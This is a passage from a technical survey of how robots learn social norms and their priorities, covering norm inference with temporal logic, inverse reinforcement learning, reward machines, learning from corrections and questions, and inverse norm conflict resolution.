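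A robot that infers norms could learn the same bad lesson, and Arnold and colleagues accept that any robot that learns morality by observation has this problem. They object to IRL because an IRL system is harder to correct afterwards. Someone can read a robot's list of norms and add "pay before leaving", but a table of hundreds of rewards may have no single entry to change.

How easy it is to read what the robot has learned depends on its size and form. Penalties of 1 for a mess and 20 for noise near a sleeper are at least as easy to read as two LTL formulas. The formula for the consent norm has two "until" conditions inside an "always", and few patients or carers could check it.

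On transfer, Arnold and colleagues point out that a robot using IRL cannot choose which situations it observes, so it may learn nothing about some situations. People should not have to demonstrate a stabbing to teach a robot that stabbing is wrong. A norm can cover every situation that meets its condition, including those the robot has never seen.

Supporters of IRL have long claimed the opposite, that a reward is the most transferable description of a task. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives conditions under which this is true. With demonstrations from one expert, the paper can guarantee transfer only to environments where actions have slightly different effects. With two or more experts whose environments respond differently enough to actions, the learned reward can transfer to any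 environment of the kind the paper studies.

Learned rules can also fail to transfer. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that constraint-learning methods tend to find the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures. For example, people pushing a heavy trolley might keep well back from a staircase because they cannot stop quickly. A light robot that learned from them might keep the same distance unnecessarily. Norm inference could have the same problem if it produced the formula "stay away from the stairs" instead of "don't fall down the stairs".

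### Rewards with memory

A designer could handle the "pay before leaving" example with a reward function by recording in each state whether the shopper has paid. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers would have to know in advance which facts about the past matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. If the state recorded the whole past instead, the robot would never be in the same state twice. They accept that a system could learn what to remember along with the reward. They argue that norm inference already does this, because a formula's automaton stores only the history needed to check the norm.

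Reward machines offer another way to add memory. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define one as an automaton that also determines the reward at each step. A machine for the shop needs two states, apart from the end of the visit:

| Machine's state | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | The shopper pays | 0 | Paid |
| Unpaid | The shopper leaves with the trinket | −100 | End |
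| Paid | The shopper leaves with the trinket | 30 | End |

The robot plans over pairs of a shop state and a machine state, as it does with a norm's automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart, but it cannot keep an unlimited count, for example of how many times the robot has entered a room. The argument about history therefore holds against rewards that depend only on the current state, but not against rewards in general.

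A robot can also learn a reward machine from behaviour. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses cases where an expert acts differently in the same state after different histories. For example, a shopper in an aisle with the trinket heads for the till if they haven't paid and for the door if they have. To explain the difference, the machine must be in a different state after each history. The method searches for the smallest machine that fits all such cases, then uses IRL to find its rewards.

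Shehab and colleagues prove that if the method has the expert's policy for long enough histories, it finds a machine that explains the expert's behaviour. In a 16-cell grid where a robot patrols four rooms in order, the proof requires histories of up to 256 steps, but six steps were enough in practice.

Some differences in reward never show up in behaviour. In one block-stacking task, the robot earns a reward forever if it finishes correctly, but earns nothing more if it first passes through a forbidden arrangement. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted this behaviour. A robot learning norms could have the same difficulty, because people may carry on in the same way whether they have just kept a norm or broken it.

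### Keeping objectives apart

A reward machine can track past events and still merge two norms into one reward. Constraint learning at least keeps the limits on behaviour separate from the task. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) considers drivers who have different destinations but all keep a safe distance from other cars. Its method treats any mixture of the drivers' safe policies as safe, then looks for the best mixture for a new task.

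Lindner and colleagues also prove that IRL can produce unsafe policies in such problems. Suppose a household allows a robot to make noise on half of all nights on average, and the robot does best by tossing a coin each night to decide. Any single reward function that makes tossing the coin optimal also makes constant noise optimal, so the robot might be noisy every night.

However, their method is poorly suited to norm conflicts. It assumes that everyone observed stays within all the limits, which people cannot do when norms conflict. It can also infer too many or too few limits, so an inferred limit may not match any norm that people hold.

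In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) claim that norm conflicts "make no sense" for systems that learn to behave acceptably without representing norms, because such systems can represent only choices between actions. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is a problem for this claim because it can keep a separate reward for each objective.

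The claim is right about a robot with a single learned reward. Suppose that, in the bedroom, waiting has a value of −9 and vacuuming −18, so the robot seems to face two bad options. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises both values by 100, to 91 and 82, without changing which policy is best. The observed behaviour fits both versions, so the robot cannot tell a norm conflict from a choice between two good options.

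A robot with separate rewards for cleanliness and quiet can compare its best result on each objective alone with its best result on both together, as it would with explicit norms. Someone would still need to tell it whether the objectives were norms or only preferences. Scheutz and Little themselves suggest that reward machines could represent the context in which a norm applies.

Explicit norms and reward functions also overlap. Kasenberg and Scheutz's NCR planner minimises a weighted sum of penalties, which amounts to maximising a reward over states that include the automata. The planner is still explicit because each penalty remains attached to a norm that a person can read.

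### What explicit norms add and what they cost

Explicit norms let a robot predict a conflict it has never seen anyone face. It might learn "clean up at once" in a house where nobody naps and "don't make noise near sleepers" in a house that is always tidy. It could then combine the norms to work out when they will conflict. It could do the same with separate rewards, but only if each reward covered situations missing from the demonstrations.

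Explicit norms can also show that people who act differently are not in conflict. Arnold and colleagues give the example of two people who see someone in pain. One calls a nurse, while the other holds the person's hand. Both follow the norm of attending to someone in pain.

The main drawback of explicit norms is that someone must supply a vocabulary for them. A robot cannot learn "pay before leaving" as an explicit norm unless it has a statement for paying and can tell when that statement is true. Reward machines have the same requirement. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that IRL usually relies on features chosen by people too. Robots might learn suitable statements from raw sensor data, though this could make the norms harder to interpret.

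*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) shows that a robot does not always need a vocabulary. In a simulated warehouse with 16 cells, the method learned a reward machine and also sorted the cells into a pickup point, a drop-off point, a danger zone and everything else. The groups have no names, so a person has to look at the cells to recognise the danger zone. The method also needs a great deal of data. For a patrol task in a grid of the same size, an exhaustive version had to handle about 414 million pairs of histories, which a more selective version reduced to about 292,000.

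A gap in the robot's vocabulary can hide a conflict completely. If a robot has no statement for "asleep", it will see people vacuum some messes at once and leave others for hours. It might conclude that they don't care much about cleaning, and never discover the norm against vacuuming while someone is asleep.

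## How can a robot learn norms by watching people?

A robot that can tell when *mess*, *asleep* and *vacuum* are true still has to work out which formulas built from these statements are norms. Norm inference treats this as a search problem. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give a robot a few observed trajectories and an MDP with known probabilities. The robot searches for short LTL formulas that explain the behaviour well.

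### Searching for a formula

A good explanation has to do more than fit the observations. The formula G ⊤, which means "always true", fits any behaviour and so explains none of it. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore compare the observed agent with one that chooses its actions at random:

score(φ) = violation cost of the observed behaviour − violation cost of random behaviour

NCR uses violation cost, a discounted count of the time steps that the robot has to leave out before the formula becomes true. Lower scores are better. A formula has a strongly negative score if the observed agent keeps it and a random agent often breaks it. "Always true" scores zero because neither agent can break it. The other objective is simplicity, measured by the number of symbols in the formula. G ¬vacuum has three and G(asleep → ¬vacuum) has five.

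A robot can calculate the observed agent's violation cost in two ways. The state-based version uses only the states the agent went through and assumes it acted at random after the observation ended. The action-based version uses the expected violation cost of a policy built from the observed actions. In each state, this policy picks at random among the actions the agent took there, or among all available actions if the robot never saw the agent in that state. The policy's expected cost reflects what the agent was trying to do, while the state-based cost also depends on how its actions happened to turn out.

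The search uses genetic programming, which imitates natural selection. Over 50 generations, it works on a population of 100 formulas, favouring the better ones, swapping parts between them and making random changes. It considers only formulas that begin with "always". It returns a set of Pareto-efficient formulas, meaning that the search found no other formula that beat any of them on one objective without being worse on the other. Someone then has to choose one from the set.

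Kasenberg and Scheutz ran the search 20 times in each of two simulated worlds. In one of them, SlimChance, an agent can reach a good state only by trying, which succeeds 1% of the time. The agent's norm was G good ("always good"), so it always tried, but in three trajectories of ten steps it reached the good state only once. The state-based search returned the right formula in two runs. In the other 18 it returned "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy.

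The action-based search found the true norm, G good, in every run. In five runs it also returned G(good ∨ X good), which requires that at every step the state be good now or at the next step. This looser formula scored −0.94 against the true norm's −0.46 (lower is better), so someone who chose by score alone would pick the wrong norm. The looser formula probably scores better because each success counts for two time steps.

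CleaningWorld has 77 states. Its robot has to keep vacuuming until the room is clean, G((X vacuum) U roomClean), but its battery runs low every few steps. In each ten-step trajectory, the robot vacuumed four times and stopped twice to recharge, and the room was still dirty at the end. Every learning run returned G roomClean ("the room is always clean") and G F roomClean ("the room must become clean again and again"). No run returned the actual norm, because G F roomClean is shorter and scored slightly better.

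Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same trajectories. That is true in this world, but if the robot later acquired a mop, "keep vacuuming" and "get the room clean" would no longer require the same behaviour.

The search is also slow. An action-based run in CleaningWorld took about nine hours on average. The time each calculation step takes grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that IRL could learn a suitable reward function for either world, and would probably do so faster.

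### When the demonstrator is balancing two norms

Norm inference looks for one formula, but *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* acknowledges that the observed behaviour may be a compromise between conflicting norms. In the bedroom example, inference can go wrong when the robot watches the person who follows both the strict cleaning norm and the noise norm, resting until the resident wakes, vacuuming once and then resting again.

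The table gives the action-based scores of four formulas, worked out by hand with a discount factor of 0.99. The resident has a 10% chance of waking at each step, and the random agent vacuums half the time.

| Formula | Meaning | Person's violation cost | Random agent's violation cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(asleep → ¬vacuum) | No vacuuming near a sleeper | 0 | 4.1 | −4.1 |
| G(mess → X ¬mess) | Clean up at once | 9.1 | 1.0 | +8.1 |
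| Both of these, joined by "and" | Clean up at once and never vacuum near a sleeper | 9.1 | 5.1 | +4.0 |
| G ¬vacuum | Never run the vacuum | 0.9 | 49.5 | −48.6 |

The cleaning norm scores worse than "always true". The random agent cleans the floor after two steps on average, while the person waits about ten steps for the resident to wake. Each step of waiting counts against the cleaning norm, even though the person cleans as soon as the noise norm allows. Joining the two norms into one formula doesn't solve this, because the formula has no weights to show that one norm took priority over the other.

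"Never run the vacuum" does best by far, because the random agent breaks it constantly and the person breaks it once. It is also shorter than the noise norm, so it would push the noise norm out of the Pareto-efficient set, even though a robot that adopted it would never vacuum.

Observations without a conflict would help. For example, if the robot watched the same person in a house where nobody naps, the cleaning norm would score about −1. But the robot can't pick them out because it doesn't yet know which norms could conflict. A fuller solution would infer several norms and their weights together, which the 2018 paper leaves to future work.

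### Reading obligations from single actions

Scheutz and Little propose a much cheaper method. Their learner makes no search through formulas. It keeps a record for each state and updates it by three rules:

- If it has seen only one action in a state, that action is obligatory there.
- If it sees different actions in the same state, all of them are permitted and none is obligatory.
- Any action it has not seen in a state is forbidden there, unless someone tells it otherwise.

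The learner then practises its task by reinforcement learning, using only actions that are obligatory or permitted. It must take the obligatory action in any state that has one, so it needs to explore only in states where the demonstrators chose different actions.

Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, where the learner had to walk from a random place to the shopping baskets. The demonstrators were software agents, not people, and were trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how good each action is in each state. For the basket task, a demonstrator trained for 2,500 episodes, with a reward of 1,000 for reaching the baskets and penalties of 1 for each step and 50 for each norm violation.

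The supermarket floor has 437 squares, and each square is a state. Eighty-eight are either inaccessible or already next to the baskets. The learner used 1,000 demonstrations to record an obligatory action in 278 of the other 349 states, or 80%. It then completed the task almost every time from the start of its own training. A Q-learning agent without these obligations needed about 1,500 episodes to do well.

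This comparison favours the constrained learner, which had 1,000 demonstrations from an agent that had already trained for 2,500 episodes, while the other agent started with nothing. In most squares the constrained learner repeated the demonstrator's move. Scheutz and Little plan a fairer comparison with behaviour cloning, which also copies demonstrations but does not describe them as norms.

They also ran an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm on the basket task. It took about 50 hours but recovered a reward function similar to the demonstrator's.

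Another algorithm looks for general norms by comparing whole trajectories. It finds the places that every trajectory passes through, in order, and checks which statements became true or false between consecutive shared places. If shoppers take different routes but all lack a basket before a certain square and have one after it, the algorithm proposes the norm F O has(agent, basket), meaning that at some time the shopper is obliged to have a basket.

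Scheutz and Little trained a second demonstrator for 75,000 episodes on complete shopping trips. They sampled two of its trajectories, one from a trip to buy chicken and one from a trip to buy lettuce. The algorithm proposed four obligations: get a basket, put something in it, pay, and go to the exit.

Only paying is clearly a norm here. A shopper who carries a single lettuce to the till by hand breaks the supposed obligation to have a basket but does nothing wrong. The obligation to pay is also too weak, because a shopper could satisfy "eventually pay" by paying after walking out. Scheutz and Little can strengthen it by recording the order of events, but this would also make "get a basket before paying" a rule.

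### Habits, accidents and broken norms

The supermarket simulation monitors twelve norms, including ones against shoplifting, colliding with people and blocking the exit. Most of the 278 obligations the learner inferred do not match these norms. The demonstrator lost a point at each step, so it took short routes, and the learner recorded the demonstrator's turns as obligations. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action that looks obligatory may only be the best one available.

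Such mistakes can create false conflicts. If the learner has recorded that it must go north from a certain square and a customer is standing in the way, this duty seems to conflict with the norm against collisions, even though a person would just walk round the customer.

Seeing more demonstrators would correct many of these errors, because people with different habits take different routes and the learner would mark each route as permitted. But marking every observed action as permitted also makes the learner miss real norms when people resolve a conflict between them differently. Suppose the learner watches two human carers on mornings when nobody can reach the supervisor. One gives the painkiller without permission and the other withholds it. The learner records both actions as permitted, as if no norm applied to either.

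If the robot had watched only the first carer, it would have recorded giving the drug as obligatory. Giving it might be the right choice on such a morning, but the record would not show that the carer broke a rule, so the robot would have no reason to explain its action to the supervisor later. Each state can hold only one obligatory action, so these records cannot represent a norm conflict. Scheutz and Little make the same criticism of systems that learn without explicit norms. The general obligations are more useful because a robot could find that two of them conflict in a new situation.

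The method also assumes that every demonstrator follows the norms. A single careless or dishonest shopper can lead the robot to treat a forbidden action as permitted. The method also assumes that actions always have their expected outcome. If an action unexpectedly puts the robot in a state it has never observed, the robot will treat every action there as forbidden and have no guidance on how to get out. Scheutz and Little suggest that general norms or background knowledge about the task might help.

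A robot can learn to violate norms even from well-behaved demonstrators if its state leaves out relevant information. If the state doesn't record payment, the robot will treat walking to the door as permitted whether or not it has paid. In the full shopping task, Scheutz and Little reduce this risk by keeping separate records for each stage of the trip.

To separate habits from norms, a robot can compare what people do with what they would have done if there were no norm. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) presents a learner that assumes other agents pursue their own rewards except where a shared norm stops them. Walking past a ripe apple on a neighbour's land is therefore good evidence of a norm, while taking a short route to the baskets is no evidence of one, because a selfish shopper would take it too.

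The learner gives each candidate norm a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. For example, it might start with a probability of 5% for "do not take apples from other people's land". If agents leave such an apple alone 90% of the time when the norm exists and 30% of the time when it does not, the odds that the norm exists triple each time the learner sees an agent leave one alone. After six such observations, the probability is about 97%.

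In their simulation, three experienced agents tended an orchard under five norms, and the learner considered 68 candidate norms. After 300 steps it had identified 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. When the experienced agents followed just one norm, only 6% of the norms it had accepted were real.

Some of the false norms nearly matched real ones, for example with a different pollution threshold. Others were about situations that never arose. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody ever moved while it was more than 55% polluted, and the learner inferred that moving then was forbidden. If a family happens to vacuum in the morning, a household robot might likewise infer that vacuuming at night is forbidden.

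The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers had to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners around the orchard to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan conclude that a better learner should distinguish a norm that people fail to keep from one that does not exist. Conflicts create the same difficulty, because a norm that people often set aside for a more important one also appears not to exist.

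### Learning from corrections

Prohibitions are especially hard to learn by watching. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) point out in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* that members of a well-behaved community rarely do what is forbidden, so an observer seldom sees anyone object to it. People may not think to mention prohibitions either. When Malle and colleagues asked 80 people about the norms in everyday scenes, the participants listed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene.

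Malle and colleagues propose a "norm learning game" in which a robot describes what it plans to do and people correct it, first in text and later in virtual reality. The robot can propose something forbidden without harming anyone. A teacher might tell it that it has mistaken the context, missed a norm or given a norm the wrong strength. The chapter does not test the game.

Current AI models also learn more from correction than from watching. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts models into simulated places such as cafés and shops, each with one hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm about, for example, which door to use or how to queue. A red cross appears on anyone who breaks the norm. After 200 steps, the model has to complete new tasks without breaking it.

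The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes in a familiar layout, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%, so most of the difficulty was in learning the norm rather than following it.

The models' statements of the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that it must keep its distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief while other agents broke the supposed rule 173 times without being penalised, and revised it only after it was penalised itself. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes. Training a small model on related exercises raised its success rate from 0% to 13.7%, but the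 model still learned almost nothing from watching, and a household robot with this weakness would have to offend people before it learned their norms.

A robot can learn several things from one correction. If someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" as it reaches for a mug, it can learn who owns the mug, that it must not take it, and that the reason is ownership. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that uses all three. Its norms are readable rules such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which forbids throwing away anything that has an owner.

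When a user forbids an action on an object, the system starts with the broadest possible rule, such as "forbid trash". It then adds conditions until the rule covers this object but few of the objects for which users have allowed the action. When a user allows something that a rule forbids, the system adds an exception to the rule. Users can also state a rule directly, and the system narrows it if it contradicts earlier examples.

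The system also reasons backwards from norms to owners:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot gives a mug a 30% chance of having an owner, and its only rule is not to throw away owned objects. If a user stops it from throwing the mug away, the probability of an owner rises to 100%, because no other rule could explain the correction. If the robot also has a rule against throwing away red objects, and gives the mug a 50% chance of being red, the probability of an owner rises only to 46%. When more than 10% of users' instructions contradict its current rules, the robot looks for new rules instead of revising its beliefs about owners.

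Tan and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated blocks with three possible owners. It had to learn three rules while trying to throw away every block, and a user corrected each mistake. It made about 6 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When the task was to collect the blocks, it again made about 6, compared with 8.75 for the other robot.

They also filmed the system on Baxter, a two-armed robot. After one user said an object was his, Baxter refused a second user's order to throw it away. When the second user claimed to be the object's only owner, Baxter obeyed, so anyone willing to lie about ownership could bypass the norm.

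Tan and colleagues leave conflicts between norms to future work. Their system learns only what is forbidden and treats everything else as allowed, so a robot can always obey all its norms by doing nothing. The system could not represent the care robot's problem, in which doing nothing also breaks a norm.

### Asking about norms

A robot can also ask people about norms before it breaks them. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, drove Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten locations on a university campus, two each of bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each one, Pepper looked around, guessed what kind of place it was in and asked for the correct label. Its guess was right at eight of the ten. Pepper then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about whether it was allowed to do things such as talk loudly, listen or walk around.

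Pepper stored each answer as an interval between 0 and 1, where [1, 1] means certainly permitted and [0, 0] means certainly not permitted. If it got a different answer in another place of the same kind, it widened the interval. For example, after hearing that it could not talk quietly in the first library but could in the second, it recorded [0, 0.5].

The results cover 24 combinations of place and action, six of which have widened intervals. Each of those six needed at least two answers, and the other 18 needed at least one. That adds up to 30 answers, and Pepper could ask at most 30 questions, so whenever it asked the same question twice about the same kind of place, it got two different answers. Four of the six intervals are [0, 0.5] and two are [0.5, 1]. The [0.5, 1] intervals presumably come from a yes followed by a no, in which case the order of the answers changed what Pepper learned.

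An experimenter typed all the answers, basing them on earlier studies of people's norms, so the experiment doesn't show how well Pepper would learn from ordinary visitors. Pepper asked only about permissions and never had to act on what it had learned. Ayub and Wagner limited it to three questions per location because they expected more would annoy people.

Newer systems try to ask people fewer questions. Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Is This?*, use a language model to infer who owns an object from the history of its use and from facts about the household. The person using an object may not own it, as when a child uses a parent's computer. The system uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to form a set of plausible owners that is likely to contain the right answer, and it asks a question only if the set is large. In a simulated home, it identified exactly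 the right owner or owners 98.8% of the time. *EgoAsk* (2026) studies how much effort people spend teaching a household robot, both when they decide what to teach and when the robot asks the questions.

A robot may be able to learn who owns what by watching people, without asking them. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) had Spot, a four-legged robot, watch people use objects in an office. When Spot was then asked to find particular belongings, such as "Simba's backpack", it succeeded in 37 of the 40 trials that depended on ownership. The method worked less well when it confused people with one another. On sitcom footage, its accuracy on ownership questions fell from 84% to 50% when Huber and colleagues swapped half of the identities.

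These systems learn who owns an object but not the norms that follow from ownership. Spot could find Simba's backpack but would not have learned whether it may move the backpack out of a doorway or lend it to a colleague who asks.

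## How can a robot learn which norm matters more?

A robot can notice a conflict using only a list of norms, but it needs to know their relative importance to resolve one. In NCR, a designer sets the norm weights by hand. A robot could instead estimate them from what people do when they cannot keep every norm. It cannot learn the weights from situations where people can keep every norm, because they would act the same way whatever the weights were. For example, someone who vacuums an empty house keeps both the cleaning norm and the noise norm.

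### What a single choice shows

Suppose there is a mess beside a sleeping resident whose alarm is about to ring. The household's strict cleaning norm requires any mess to be gone at the next step. A person who vacuums now breaks the noise norm for one step, while one who waits breaks the cleaning norm at every step until the alarm. Let w₁ be the weight of the cleaning norm and w₂ the weight of the noise norm.

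If the alarm is one step away and the person waits, the robot learns only that w₂ is larger than w₁, not by how much. If the alarm is three steps away and the person still waits, they have accepted three steps of mess to avoid one step of noise. Without discounting, w₂ must then be more than three times w₁. With NCR's discount factor of 0.99, it must be more than 2.97 times w₁.

However long the person waits, the robot learns only a lower limit on w₂. To find an upper limit, it has to see the person break the noise norm. If the same person vacuums when the alarm is ten steps away, w₂ is less than 9.56 times w₁. If the weights sum to one, the two choices imply that w₂ is between about 0.75 and 0.91, and every value in that range fits both choices equally well.

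A robot therefore learns little from a household in which one norm always takes priority. In the earlier version of the bedroom, where the break-even ratio is about 10.2, someone who always waits might have a ratio of 11 or 11,000. If the sleeper were heavier, with a 5% chance of waking at each step instead of 10%, a person with a ratio of 11 would vacuum at once, while a person with a ratio of 11,000 would still wait.

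### Inverse norm conflict resolution

Kasenberg and Scheutz designed inverse norm conflict resolution (INCR) to turn a person's observed choices into weights. The robot starts with an MDP with known probabilities, some observed trajectories and the norms written as LTL formulas. It then looks for the weights that make NCR's behaviour most like the person's. The weights cannot be negative, and they must sum to one because multiplying them all by the same positive number would not change any decision.

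The robot first builds an observed policy, as in action-based norm inference, by giving equal probability in each state to every action the person took there at least once. The states are those of the product MDP, so each one includes the status of every norm as well as the state of the room.

Next, the robot uses value iteration, as NCR does, to calculate Q(x, a), the expected violation cost of taking action a in product state x under its current weights. It also keeps a separate total for each norm, which shows how much of the cost comes from noise and how much from mess.

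NCR would always pick the action with the lowest cost. INCR replaces it with a softened policy, also called a Boltzmann policy, which strongly favours cheap actions but gives every action some probability:

π(x, a) = exp(−β Q(x, a)) / Σ exp(−β Q(x, b)), summed over all actions b

β sets how strongly the policy favours lower-cost actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz use β = 150 in their experiment. With that value, if two actions have costs of 0.10 and 0.12, the policy chooses the lower-cost one with a probability of about 95%. A slight change in a weight can make NCR's choice jump from one action to another, whereas the softened policy changes smoothly, so the robot can tell in which direction to adjust the weights.

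The robot measures the mismatch between the observed policy and the softened policy by relative entropy:

D(x) = Σ observed(x, a) × log [observed(x, a) / π(x, a)], summed over all actions a

D(x) is zero if the two policies agree in state x and grows as the softened policy gives less probability to what the person did. Relative entropy is undefined if the second policy gives zero probability to an action the first one takes, which is another reason for softening. The robot adds up the mismatch along the paths the observed policy would follow, discounting later steps, so states the person never visited contribute nothing.

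Finally, the robot reduces this total by gradient descent, which means taking many small steps in the direction that lowers it fastest. In each state, the direction for norm i is approximately:

β × (expected violations of norm i after the observed actions − expected violations of norm i after the softened policy's actions)

If the person breaks the cleaning norm more than the softened policy would, this number is positive and the robot lowers the weight of that norm. After each step, the robot moves the weights to the nearest set that is non-negative and sums to one. The formula is approximate because it ignores how changing the weights also changes the best later actions. Kasenberg and Scheutz report that it works well in practice. To save time, they run only one round of value iteration between steps, without waiting for the costs to settle.

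### The grid experiment

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested INCR on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. The top-left cell is "good" and the cell between them is "bad". One norm requires the agent to be in the good cell at all times (weight w₁), and the other requires it never to be in the bad cell (weight w₂). The agent can move north, south, east or west. Each move succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise, the agent moves in one of the other three directions, or stays where it is if a wall is in the way.

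The best route depends on the ratio of w₂ to w₁. The agent goes straight through the bad cell if the ratio is below about 1.82, through the centre if it is between 1.82 and 9.5, and round the right-hand side if it is between 9.5 and 14. Above 14, it gives up on the good cell and only avoids the bad one.

The demonstrator was a software agent running NCR. It provided ten episodes of ten steps each for each of the four kinds of behaviour. The learner received the two real norms and two distractors that the demonstrator did not have, "always avoid the good cell" and "always be in the bad cell". The recovered weights are listed in that order, with the real norms first.

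| What the demonstrator does | True w₁, w₂ | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| Goes through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
| Goes round the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
| Gives up on the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, the learner gave the distractors almost no weight and found a ratio in the right range. Its policy matched the demonstrator's in all nine cells, including one in which it had never seen the demonstrator act. It did not recover the exact weights, which could not be determined from the behaviour. In the second case, for example, the true ratio was 3 and the recovered ratio was about 2.1, but both produce a path through the centre.

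In the fourth case, the learner wrongly gave no weight to being in the good cell and some weight to avoiding it. The demonstrator valued the good cell, but not enough to risk slipping into the bad cell next to it. Because the demonstrator would even leave the good cell to avoid that risk, it looked like an agent that disliked both cells.

The demonstrator would leave the bad cell through the good cell, while the learner would leave it through the centre. But the demonstrator enters the bad cell in only about one episode in ten, so ten episodes could easily contain no example of this. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that β was too low, and say that raising it gives better results but takes longer. A higher β would not help a learner that had never seen the demonstrator leave the bad cell.

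A household robot could make the same mistake about a norm that people hold but can rarely follow. If a carer never stops to chat because patients always need urgent help, the robot might conclude that the carer thinks chatting is wrong.

### Why the weights drift towards extremes

The robot could deal with thin evidence by reporting a range of weights. INCR instead returns a single set, and its measure of mismatch favours extreme ones. The bedroom with the alarm one step away shows why. If the robot has only seen the person wait, the observed policy gives waiting a probability of 1. The softened policy can never reach 1, but it gets closer as the difference in cost grows:

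probability of waiting = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w₂ − w₁)))

With β = 5, weights of 0.4 on cleaning and 0.6 on noise give waiting a probability of 73%, while weights of 0 and 1 give it 99.3%. The mismatch falls from 0.31 to 0.007, so gradient descent keeps moving weight from cleaning to noise until the cleaning norm has none. The person's true weights might still be 0.4 and 0.6. A robot that adopted weights of 0 and 1 would never clean near a sleeper if cleaning made any noise.

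A higher β weakens the drift but doesn't supply the missing information. With β = 150, the mismatch at 0.4 and 0.6 is less than one part in a trillion, so the robot barely changes the weights further. Where they stop within the range that fits the behaviour depends on where they started and how large the robot's steps were.

A single lapse can shift the weights in the other direction. Suppose the person waits on 19 mornings and vacuums on one, always in the same state. INCR treats both actions as permissible and gives each a probability of one half, regardless of how often the person chose it. The softened policy matches these probabilities only if the two actions have the same cost, so the best-fitting weights are equal.

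A robot could avoid both problems by keeping a probability distribution over all possible sets of weights. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou et al., 2022) does this for constraints, with a method that also works when demonstrators act imperfectly. In the alarm example, suppose the robot starts with all values of w₂ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first choice would rule out values below 0.5 and leave the rest equally likely. The average would then be 0.75, and the spread of the distribution would show how uncertain that estimate is.

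INCR also needs someone to supply the candidate norms, although the distractor test suggests that a robot could include doubtful candidates from norm inference and let their weights fall to zero. But INCR's computation, like NCR's, grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes it impractical on real systems.

### Importance that depends on context

INCR gives each norm one weight for all situations. A formula such as G(asleep → ¬vacuum) can specify when a norm applies, but not that quiet matters more when the resident is ill. A designer could split the norm into one for healthy sleepers and another for ill sleepers, but the robot would then have an extra norm to plan with.

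*Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for a robot to learn how the priorities of norms change with context. Each norm has its own reward function over the state of the task, such as the robot's position. A small neural network takes in the state and the context, such as which guests want a drink, and gives each norm an activation score. The scores sum to one. The robot then follows either the score-weighted average of the reward functions or the reward function of the highest-scoring norm. It learns both the reward functions and the network from demonstrations.

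Keeping context out of the state greatly reduces computation. One of Guo and colleagues' test scenarios is a cocktail party with five guests on a map of 225 squares. Each guest either wants something or does not, so there are 32 possible contexts. A standard learner that includes the context in its state would have 7,200 states. The work in each round grows with the square of the number of states, so this learner would have to consider nearly 52 million pairs of states for each action. With one reward function for the task and one for each guest, the robot considers about 304,000. With ten guests, the standard learner would have to consider about 95,000 times as many pairs as the robot. The measured running time of Guo and colleagues' method grew linearly with the number of guests, while those of three standard IRL methods grew exponentially.

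At the party, the robot has to reach the kitchen, serving the nearest guest who wants something along the way and not disturbing the others. In the other scenario, a supply car follows a faster marathon runner, who sometimes stops at a supply point for four time steps. The car should go to the supply point if the runner is taking a break there and keep away otherwise. In both scenarios, the learner had 500 demonstrations from a simulated expert.

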